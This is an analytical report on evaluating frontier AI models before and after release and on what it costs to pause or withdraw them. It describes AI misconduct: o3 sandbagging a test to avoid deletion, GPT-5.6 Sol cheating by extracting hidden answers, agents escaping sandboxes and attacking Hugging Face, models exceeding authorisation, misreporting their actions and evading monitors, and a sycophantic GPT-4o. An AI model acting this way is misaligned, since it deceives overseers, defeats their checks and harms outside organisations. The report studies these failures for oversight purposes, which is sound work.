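People also learn little from a test if the model recognises it and behaves differently as a result. In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien distinguishes two ways this can spoil the result. A model may deliberately do badly on a test of ability, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave better than usual on a test of its tendencies. He describes a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave OpenAI's o3 a chemistry test along with a hidden note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the right answers but then submitted answers that earned a failing score.

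The error can also make a model look worse than it is. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that a model may misbehave in a simulation because it detects that its actions there have no consequences.

Evaluation awareness has tended to rise during training. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that it rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic reported a rise from 20% to 80% across Claude Sonnet 4.5's training, counting cases where the model put its awareness into words. The two results come from different tests, so only their direction can be compared.

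Li and colleagues also collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to say which were which. Their main statistic, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families. Scores rose from 0.76 to 0.87 in Google's family and from 0.78 to 0.83 in OpenAI's.

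The ability to spot a test plausibly grows along with other abilities, since it takes knowledge of what tests look like and some skill at reading small clues. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites separate work from 2025 that found that test awareness grows with model size. The comparison by Li and colleagues can't fully separate the effects of model size and age, because Anthropic's lowest scorer, Claude Haiku 4.5, belongs to its line of small models.

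There are other reasons for caution about the exact numbers. A badly chosen set of questions could lower a model's score by up to 0.08, which is more than the difference between OpenAI's oldest and newest models. The researchers treat their results as an upper bound, because a model that can spot a test when asked may never consider the question unprompted. They also had to assume that the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested.

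Testers can't solve this problem by counting how often a model mentions that it suspects a test. O'Brien reports UK AI Security Institute figures showing that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Counting only the disclosures would have wrongly suggested that awareness had fallen sharply.

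*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found a similar mismatch in six open models with 7 billion to 49 billion parameters. A simple classifier could tell test questions from real users' prompts by the models' internal activity. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign of awareness of being tested, and the internal signal hardly predicted which answers showed it.

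They also tested the two Olmo 3 models, whose developers publish checkpoints from each stage of training. The raw pretrained models already distinguished tests from real use to some extent. The distinction became clearer after the first stage of post-training, in which a model learns from example answers, and then stayed about the same. This gives early tests a small advantage, since a raw checkpoint is probably worse at recognising a test than the assistant made from it. However, these models are much smaller than frontier models, in which awareness may develop differently.

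Researchers still disagree about how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises the work so far. One group strengthened or weakened this awareness inside models and found that safety-related behaviour shifted, but the size and direction of the shift varied by model. Schoen and colleagues changed a model's rate of covert actions by inserting or removing reasoning about tests in its written thoughts. Knecht and colleagues did something similar with open reasoning models in 2026 and found small effects at most.

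The size of the effect matters to anyone comparing two models. In an invented example, a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations of a certain kind, recognises 72% of tests, and always behaves well when it recognises one. Testers would see it misbehave in 2.8% of tests. Its successor misbehaves in 13% of real situations but recognises 80% of tests, so testers would see it misbehave in only 2.6% of them and could wrongly conclude that it behaves better. Real models are unlikely to be this consistent, and if Knecht and colleagues' finding holds generally, the distortion would be slight. But testers can't tell from the 2.6% alone whether the distortion is slight or large.

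This has already left at least one late test without a result. Heidari and colleagues note that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment, a judgement about whether a model's tendencies match what its developer intends, for a frontier model. The model's outputs showed awareness of being tested so often that the evaluator thought its own tests unreliable. Declining was probably the right decision, but the developer had waited for a finished model and still got no answer from that evaluator.

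### Three readings of one model

Tests of ability have a different problem, because the best models have outgrown many of them. METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes people. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that the method needs some tasks that the model can do and others that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which made it difficult to set an upper limit. METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

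METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even its enlarged set of tasks as "nearly saturated". By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

The next month METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The result of the evaluation depended almost entirely on how METR chose to score these attempts.

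| How METR treated the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counted as failures (its usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | none reported |

The highest reading is at least 24 times the lowest. If time horizons double about every four months, as they have recently, that gap equals roughly a year and a half of progress. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the lowest reading puts the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February.

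None of the scoring rules is obviously right. The model might have managed some of the tasks that METR marked as failures if it had tried to do them properly. Counting the attempts as successes gives the model credit for long pieces of software work that it never did. Breaking into the answer key is also evidence of a skill that matters to someone worried about hacking, and a single number for task length doesn't capture that skill.

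METR said it considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and couldn't fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. So even with the finished model, METR relied partly on a trend, as people do when they forecast from early tests.

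Relying on the trend may have been sensible. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) re-ran METR's analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift an individual model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler adds that one possible bias, which METR's public data can't rule out, might change the doubling time too. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that the time horizon scale is uneven. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

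The evaluation was still useful because it found that GPT-5.6 Sol had a habit of cheating, which no curve would have predicted. OpenAI's own incident reports also included attempts to hide misconduct. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and shared these incidents, since that suggested OpenAI would notice worse ones. But METR also said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A traditional pre-release test can't settle whether such models behave better or are just better at hiding misconduct.

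METR has since released harder tasks. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title includes the phrase "are getting harder to measure". The update includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and tasks that call for judgement. In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

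These tasks are probably more informative about real research than coding problems with automatic marking. But when experts have to grade each answer, testing is slower and the grades are more open to dispute, so better measurement may take more time, which testers lack.

Tests can also exaggerate what a model can do. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares charts of AI progress with data that OpenAI and Google have released about AI use inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could handle grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart implies. Naam is arguing against forecasts of imminent superintelligence, and the company data depend on which jobs staff choose to hand over. Still, the comparison is a good reason not to assume that a model with a long time horizon can handle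 ordinary work tasks of that length. Because tests can err in either direction, evaluators can't correct for the gap by always adjusting scores the same way.

### Days instead of weeks

Some of the uncertainty in pre-release tests comes from how little time the testers have. In July 2026, some outside testers told Axios that companies were giving them far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). Testers also often share a single connection to the model with a usage cap, so they can't run large evaluations before release.

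Drawing out a model's full ability takes repeated attempts with different tools and prompts. GPT-4 Turbo's first testers made little effort to do this and got a result far below what better tools later achieved, and a team with only three days may do the same. Short testing periods therefore tend to underestimate the model, as early tests do. They also rule out some kinds of test. Uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people carry out a harmful task compared with existing tools, are among the strongest signals of real-world risk, but O'Brien notes that they need human subjects and a lot of time, so they rarely fit between the end of training and release.

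Money limits the tests too. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, built on serious unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against governments. Chan, who had left METR by then, traced many of these limits to companies granting access voluntarily, which means testers have to stay on good terms with them.

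METR lacks the capacity to keep up with every release, so it warns on its time horizons page that measurements may appear some time after a model's release or not at all. For some models, then, a test that is supposed to inform the release provides evidence only afterward.

Companies can give evaluators more access when they choose to. METR spent 11 weeks investigating AI research inside Anthropic in 2026, The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. But according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*, Anthropic removed from the public version most of the reasoning behind METR's estimate of how much of the company's faster progress was due to AI.

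### What came to light after release

Post-release evidence avoids several of these problems. It comes from people using the model for their own aims, there is far more of it, and nobody has to guess whether a test resembles actual use. It can also show things that no test of a model could. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers had used its model Claude to carry out much of an espionage campaign against other organisations. Anthropic discovered the campaign by investigating suspicious activity on its own service. A pre-release test could have measured how well Claude hacks, but it couldn't have shown that attackers would rely on it for a spying operation.

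The discovery depended on the attackers using Anthropic's computers, where the company could examine their activity. If they had downloaded an open model and run it themselves, no developer would have had any logs to examine. Bengio and colleagues note that people can use open-weight models outside monitored environments, which makes misuse harder to trace and prevent. Developers can therefore learn least about how people use open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw after release.

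Even with logs, a company finds only the misuse that it recognises, and it decides how much of that to publish. A single case proves that a kind of misuse is possible but doesn't show how common it is. Bengio and colleagues find that misuse in scams, fraud and blackmail is well documented, but that systematic data on its prevalence and severity are still limited. They add that a lack of incident reporting and monitoring makes it hard to judge how well current precautions work. O'Brien, citing a review by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, notes that methods for monitoring released systems are also at an early stage. There is broad agreement that such monitoring is needed, but few methods have been validated.

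A recorded case also does not show what the model contributed. Investigators may establish that attackers used a model without knowing whether the attackers would have succeeded anyway, by hand or with a different product. To find out, they would need to compare them with a similar group of attackers who did not have the model, and such a group will rarely be available. Harms that are slow or spread over many people, like those of the car, are even harder to connect to one model.

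Waiting teaches people least about rare and severe harms. Suppose one person thinks a released model has a 1% chance each year of contributing to a catastrophe, and another thinks the chance is 10%. A year without one is 99% likely on the first view and 90% likely on the second. That is a ratio of only 1.1, so the year should barely sway anyone undecided between the two views. After ten such years, the ratio would still be only about 2.6.

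## Can a model do harm before its pre-release test?

Most AI safety rules treat public release as the moment that matters. A developer complies with such a rule if it finishes its main tests a week before launch, even if its own staff have been using the model for months. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a short essay from January 2025, challenges the assumption behind these rules.

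METR argued that testing before sale makes sense for cars and toys because they mainly endanger the people who buy them. A powerful model can endanger the public while it is still on its developer's computers. Thieves could copy the weights, or employees could misuse the model. The model, working as an agent inside the company, could also sabotage research or copy its own weights to outside machines. People outside the company may not know the model exists, so they can't prepare for it or object to it.

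Theft matters especially for timing, because stopping work on the model doesn't end the risk. If customers or staff misuse a model, the company can withdraw their access. But once training has produced the weights, someone can steal them even if nobody uses the model again. METR therefore considers training much less reversible than offering a model through a company's own service. The company can lock the weights away, as OpenAI (2026) did with one model in July, but then it can't use the model either. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, think an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a public one. If so, a long period of internal use prolongs the exposure to theft without increasing the risk on any given day.

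Delaney and colleagues estimate that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months. Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April. During such periods, staff may work with versions that lack the filters customers get, and the model often has access to the company's code and training systems.

METR recommended that developers forecast the abilities of planned models, avoid training any that their safeguards couldn't handle, and test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest. It also recommended that they secure the weights before building anything stronger, monitor internal use, and publish how they decide whether to train larger models. It said pre-release tests were still probably necessary to stop customers from misusing a model.

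### Three cases from 2026

In January 2025 this argument was about things that could happen. By the summer of 2026 there were several cases to judge it by.

In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software. It ran them as agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and meant them to work separately and without internet access. The agents got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for ways to get a passing score. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

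Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A rule requiring tests before release would not have covered this model.

OpenAI had warnings long before the attack. In mid-May, during training, agents began leaving messages for one another without permission, and an internal team noticed some of this activity late that month. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. OpenAI later reported that the staff on call traced it to the software test but advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected service offline and tightened its controls, then resumed testing on 7 July. The agents were exchanging messages again the next day.

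Collingridge expected knowledge to arrive after control had become difficult. In this case, some people at OpenAI knew part of what was happening while stopping was still easy, but the leaders responsible for the response did not know how much the agents had been communicating. The evidence for these early weeks is OpenAI's own account, because the company only let Wijk and colleagues investigate the period starting on 26 June.

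OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but an outside partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Two of the organisations had not noticed anything, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress complained in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

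That search missed some records. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. By August, customers had been using the finished model for about six months.

The third case concerns ordinary internal use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on its own for very long periods, which a limited group of staff used under monitoring. OpenAI's existing tests had not covered some of its failures. In one task, staff told the model to post its results only to an internal channel, but it got around a restriction and submitted them to a public site, whereas earlier models had given up. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sessions, and then restored limited access.

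| Case | Stage of the model's life | When it happened | When the developer found out | When the public was told |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Test of a research model with no planned release | 11–13 July, after warning signs from May | 19–20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | Tests of ability before release | From April | 23–24 July | 30 July |
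| Anthropic's fourth incident | Test of an early version | January | August | September |
| OpenAI's long-running model | Limited internal use | No date given | While staff were using it | 20 July, several weeks after access resumed |

OpenAI handled the long-running model best, since few people had access, someone was watching and the company could stop it. The company quickly closed the public submission, but other people had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries in the same contest cite it. The method was a faster way to train a small language model, so sharing it did no harm, but a dangerous result would have been just as hard to take back.

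These cases support METR's claim about models that act harmfully inside a company. They provide little evidence about theft or misuse by employees, because neither played a part in them. Some separate evidence suggests that protection can be weaker for people who aren't customers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not cover these conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. A missing filter removes one safeguard against misuse, though it isn't misuse itself.

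METR's point about secrecy also holds up fairly well. In August, Anthropic revealed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Outsiders learned about OpenAI's research model only because of the attack.

### When the test is the risky use

Developers usually test a model to find out which safeguards it needs. To measure its full ability, they switch off the safeguards that would apply to customers, and in a hacking test they tell it to attack something. Such a test can be riskier than anything a customer could do with the released version. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model would compromise the systems around it, and found that the rate could be more than a hundred times lower when the model ran with ChatGPT's software and instructions.

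Some safeguards therefore have to come before the test that would show whether they are needed, but they don't have to distort its result. Training a model to refuse hacking requests would lower its score, but isolating the computer it runs on mostly would not, and neither would monitoring the run or giving someone the authority to end it. OpenAI already used software to monitor its models' written reasoning in many training runs, but not in these tests. It estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The older version might have done less well, since the current one has had the benefit of hindsight.

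It is harder to know how strong the isolation should be, because that depends on the ability the test hasn't measured yet. OpenAI had checked its sandbox, but the agents still got out through flaws nobody knew about. A developer can only forecast that ability from smaller or earlier models, and such forecasts tend to be too low. It would therefore be sensible to build the sandbox for a considerably stronger model than the developer expects.

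It can also test the sandbox before it tests the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to let the model try to break out under close supervision, with no internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox, before the main evaluation starts. Testers should also confirm that each task has a solution. OpenAI's test included 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that looked for a way to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks.

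This complicates METR's recommendation to test earlier. Earlier tests mean more runs, often on versions that have had less safety training. If a developer doesn't also introduce containment and monitoring earlier, testing earlier may only make accidents happen sooner.

### A review before internal use

Before Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic let staff use a new version as soon as it had passed the checks run during training. It added a 24-hour review for Mythos Preview because the model's abilities had grown so much. The model's system card, which reports its tests, describes the procedure. During the review, only a small group could use the model, and nobody could use it in the company's agent tools. Specialists ran about a dozen checks in parallel. They tried to get the model to steal its own weights, looked for signs that it was hiding abilities, and replayed a week of real requests from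 staff. Research leaders then decided whether to allow wider use.

The reviewers found no sign of coherent hidden goals, and the model refused to help with stealing weights even under pressure. They also found that it was better than its predecessor at completing secret side tasks without a monitor noticing, and that it sometimes claimed to have carried out steps it had not. Anthropic allowed internal use and later recorded a few dozen significant incidents. The most serious behaviour appeared only during this monitored use. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) mentions a case where staff asked the model to end one evaluation job and it shut down others as well.

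A day is long enough to find common and obvious failures, but not necessarily rare ones. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses, and clearly dishonest acts by earlier versions in fewer than 0.0002%. At those rates, reviewers would need to check at least 30,000 responses to be fairly sure of seeing one such attempt, and at least 1.5 million to be fairly sure of seeing one dishonest act. A company could test many responses in a day by running many copies of the model at once, but this would help only if the test situations resembled real work. Anthropic found that difficult to achieve, because limiting access to a small group also limited the variety of work the model was given.

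Running more copies doesn't help with failures that take a long time to develop. The runs in which Claude models broke into outside systems took about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so the longest could not have finished within a one-day review. At OpenAI, the agents started exchanging messages on 8 July and attacked Hugging Face on 11 July. A one-day review could have caught the messages but not the attack, and would have helped only if the reviewers had treated the messages as a reason to stop.

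Tests of a model's tendencies can also mislead the people who decide on internal use. Every version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic used looked safer than Claude Opus 4.6 on such tests, yet Anthropic considered the new model more dangerous. It attributes the greater danger to the model's stronger abilities and to the harder work that staff gave it as a result. A review that only compares the new model's behavior with the old one's would miss this danger.

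Anthropic thought the review was worthwhile and plans to repeat it. Verma and Tkeshelashvili also consider advance tests necessary, but they want to control models mainly by widening access in stages, monitoring live use and renewing permission regularly. Their approach seems right for internal use, where the developer can see everything the model does and can end access in minutes.

### Is better containment enough?

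Someone could accept all these facts and still argue that the incidents were failures of containment, so developers should fix their sandboxes rather than move the main tests. Anthropic took roughly this position in July, when it called its three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It still believes that none of them would have occurred if the test environments had been isolated as intended. An open internet connection is an ordinary fault that is easy to fix, and developers can find it without evaluating the model earlier.

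Anthropic has since withdrawn part of its July interpretation. It had relied on the models' own statements that they were in a simulation, but later found that the models tended to discount good evidence that the internet was real. When it recreated the most worrying incident as a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about how far these figures apply outside a simulation. It also admits that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

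The UK AI Security Institute reported another incident in August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. This incident is harder to blame on containment because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Some tests need that access to be realistic, and no sandbox can prevent harm through a connection the tester has opened. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

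Isolation is still probably the best single remedy for accidents during tests, because a model under test rarely needs to reach anything outside. But Delaney and colleagues point out that a model meant to automate AI research will need extensive access to the company's code, training systems and computing power. If the company isolates the model from all of these, it can't do the work. For internal use, companies therefore have to rely more on monitoring, and on a review of the model's conduct before it gets access.

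Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, goes further in a post that Axios quoted: "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". Some evaluators accordingly want outside testers to work inside the company during training, long before a launch. But Hobbhahn's claim is too strong for misuse by customers, which still begins when they get access. A developer can reasonably wait until shortly before release to test how well its safeguards resist hostile users, since the safeguards may not be finished any earlier. It can't wait that long to test the model's own conduct if staff are already letting the model work on the company's systems.

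## What does it cost to change course at each stage?

A bad test result helps only if the developer acts on it. Under the Collingridge dilemma, acting should get more expensive at every stage. Between April 2025 and November 2026, AI companies paused, delayed, rolled back and suspended models often enough to check this prediction against what happened.

### Money already spent and costs still to come

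Suppose a model will cost $400 million to train and its developer expects it to earn $450 million. After the developer has spent $300 million, a test reveals a serious fault that would cost an extra $80 million to repair. The money already spent shouldn't affect the developer's choice. Finishing and repairing the model will cost another $180 million, far less than the $450 million it should earn, so the developer should carry on. But if the developer had known about the fault during planning, it would have faced the full $480 million cost and should have chosen a different plan.

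If the developer can't repair the fault and has to start again, the second $400 million does count, because it hasn't been spent yet. Starting again also takes time. If rivals release better models in the meantime and the new model would earn only $300 million, the developer should give up. Releasing the faulty model just because of the money already spent on it would be a mistake, though people under pressure do argue for this.

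A developer that holds a model back gives up what customers would have paid for it, minus what they go on paying for the older model. It may also lose customers to a rival that releases first. Once people use a model, they also lose something if it is withdrawn, and this loss may never appear in the developer's accounts. If a pause idles computers the developer has already paid for, the developer loses only the value of the work they could have done, and it can often move them to other jobs.

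### Changing the plan or stopping a run

During planning, a developer can change a model's size, data or training method for little more than the cost of its staff's time. The main exception is when the developer has reserved computers for a run and has nothing else for them to do.

A developer that stops a training run can resume from the latest checkpoint, losing time but hardly any computation. If the training itself caused a fault, the developer has to return to a checkpoint from before the fault appeared, or start over, and pay to repeat the training.

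OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are the best-documented examples. On 20 July, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down the container service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. (Containers are separate software environments in which programs run.) OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives a reward signal when it does well. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, more than five weeks after the shutdown.

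Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that work on products for customers continued, so the immediate loss of revenue was probably small. Research was affected more. OpenAI said that securing its research systems had brought "great cost and delays", but gave no figure. Kahn (2026) noted in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* that Anthropic also paused some training for a time that summer.

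Some of the cost continued after the pause. OpenAI now runs software that inspects its models' internal activity and actions for signs of trouble, and it estimates that this takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. This is a running cost of corrigibility, which the developer accepts so that it can notice a problem and stop it cheaply.

OpenAI also expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert about it is false. About a month after OpenAI set this rule, on 20 September, an agent in a training run found a way to contact an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this about 15 minutes later, and a reviewer started work three minutes after that, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report. But the run continued for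 about two and a half hours. It should have stopped automatically, and when it didn't, staff were confused about whether they should stop it, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Either the alert didn't have the highest priority or nobody followed the rule. Switching off the run was easy, and almost all of the delay came from people deciding whether to do it.

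OpenAI then abandoned the model from that run, even though the reward signal had correctly penalised the agent's behaviour. It planned to start a new run with additional alignment measures. The company was evidently willing to lose the money it had already spent, but it may not have lost much, because abandoning a run is cheap near its start and nobody outside OpenAI knows how far this one had got.

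Around 25 September, OpenAI paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with their use of tools. This was its second halt in three months, and it expected to "hit pause" again, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). Training resumed about six days later, on 1 October, with internet access blocked, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026).

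OpenAI used the pause to have teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. They also found one in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites rely on, so the pause was useful to people outside OpenAI too.

It is harder to tell whether six days were enough. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a review they had done earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

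### Retraining, delaying or limiting a finished model

Once a model is finished, the developer can often redo post-training without repeating pretraining, so a fault from post-training is cheaper to fix than one from the pretraining data. The developer can also postpone the release, or release the model with some abilities blocked.

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra in its largest training run so far, using more than 100,000 specialised chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). On 7 August OpenAI announced that it was slowing work on Astra because the model might have reached the highest level of hacking ability in its safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over this risk. OpenAI confirmed on 1 September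 that Astra had reached that level, and began the release two days later. The planned release date was never clear to outsiders, so they can't tell how many of the 27 days between the August announcement and the release were a delay.

During that time, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test that tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also limited Astra's most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers at first, with wider access for defensive security work to follow.

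Limiting a model costs the developer less than withholding it, because most customers never wanted the blocked functions and will pay for the rest. Much of the burden falls on people with legitimate work. OpenAI warned that its checks would sometimes slow or stop lawful security work, as well as work with no obvious connection to security, such as long-running agent tasks. If the misalignment monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but if a company reaches the model through its own software, the task stops.

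On 28 September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an update it had planned to release in October. Tests had shown that the model sometimes went beyond what it was authorised to do and didn't always report its actions accurately (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It had also done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. The decision came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, which would have been a good moment to promote a new model.

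In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, nearly two months after it shelved the earlier update, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Two months is probably too short to build a model of this size from scratch, so OpenAI most likely kept the pretrained model and redid the later training.

The delay doesn't seem to have hurt the company much. Customers could still use GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI gave up only the extra revenue that an improved version would have brought. It was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion when it released GPT-6.2. It had postponed its stock market listing until the following year, but Bloomberg doesn't connect this with the shelved model. OpenAI also said that GPT-6.2 beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. The comparison is OpenAI's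 own, but it doesn't suggest that the company lost much ground to its closest rival.

### Withdrawing a released model

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see the problem. That night it changed the instructions the model receives before every conversation, which quickly removed much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. ChatGPT had 500 million active users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025), and free users got the old version back before paying ones.

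A fault that could affect hundreds of millions of people therefore lasted less than a week, and the correction probably cost the company very little. But OpenAI could have avoided the problem before the launch. It admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that some of its expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. However, its automated tests looked good, the small group of users who tried the update liked it, and its release process had no specific test for sycophancy. Managers chose to launch, and later called this the wrong decision. Holding the update back would have been very easy, because the previous version worked and updates were routine. Even when changing course is very easy, the people in charge may not do it if the evidence is a few testers' impressions and the scores are good.

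A few months later OpenAI learned that an old model can be harder to remove than a new one. When it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users had become attached to the older model's manner and complained, and within days OpenAI let paying subscribers use it again. OpenAI hadn't removed the model for safety reasons, and it could easily reverse the decision. But GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for well over a year, and in May OpenAI had noted that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than they had a year earlier. If OpenAI had wanted to withdraw the model because of those conversations, it would have faced protests from the people it was trying to protect.

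A US government order prompted the most abrupt withdrawal. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted partners. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, it received the order to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, write code that exploited one.

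The order allowed Americans to use the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Willison (2026), whose script sent Fable 5 a message every minute, lost access at 9:59 pm, less than five hours after the order arrived. The suspension lasted 19 days, according to *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026).

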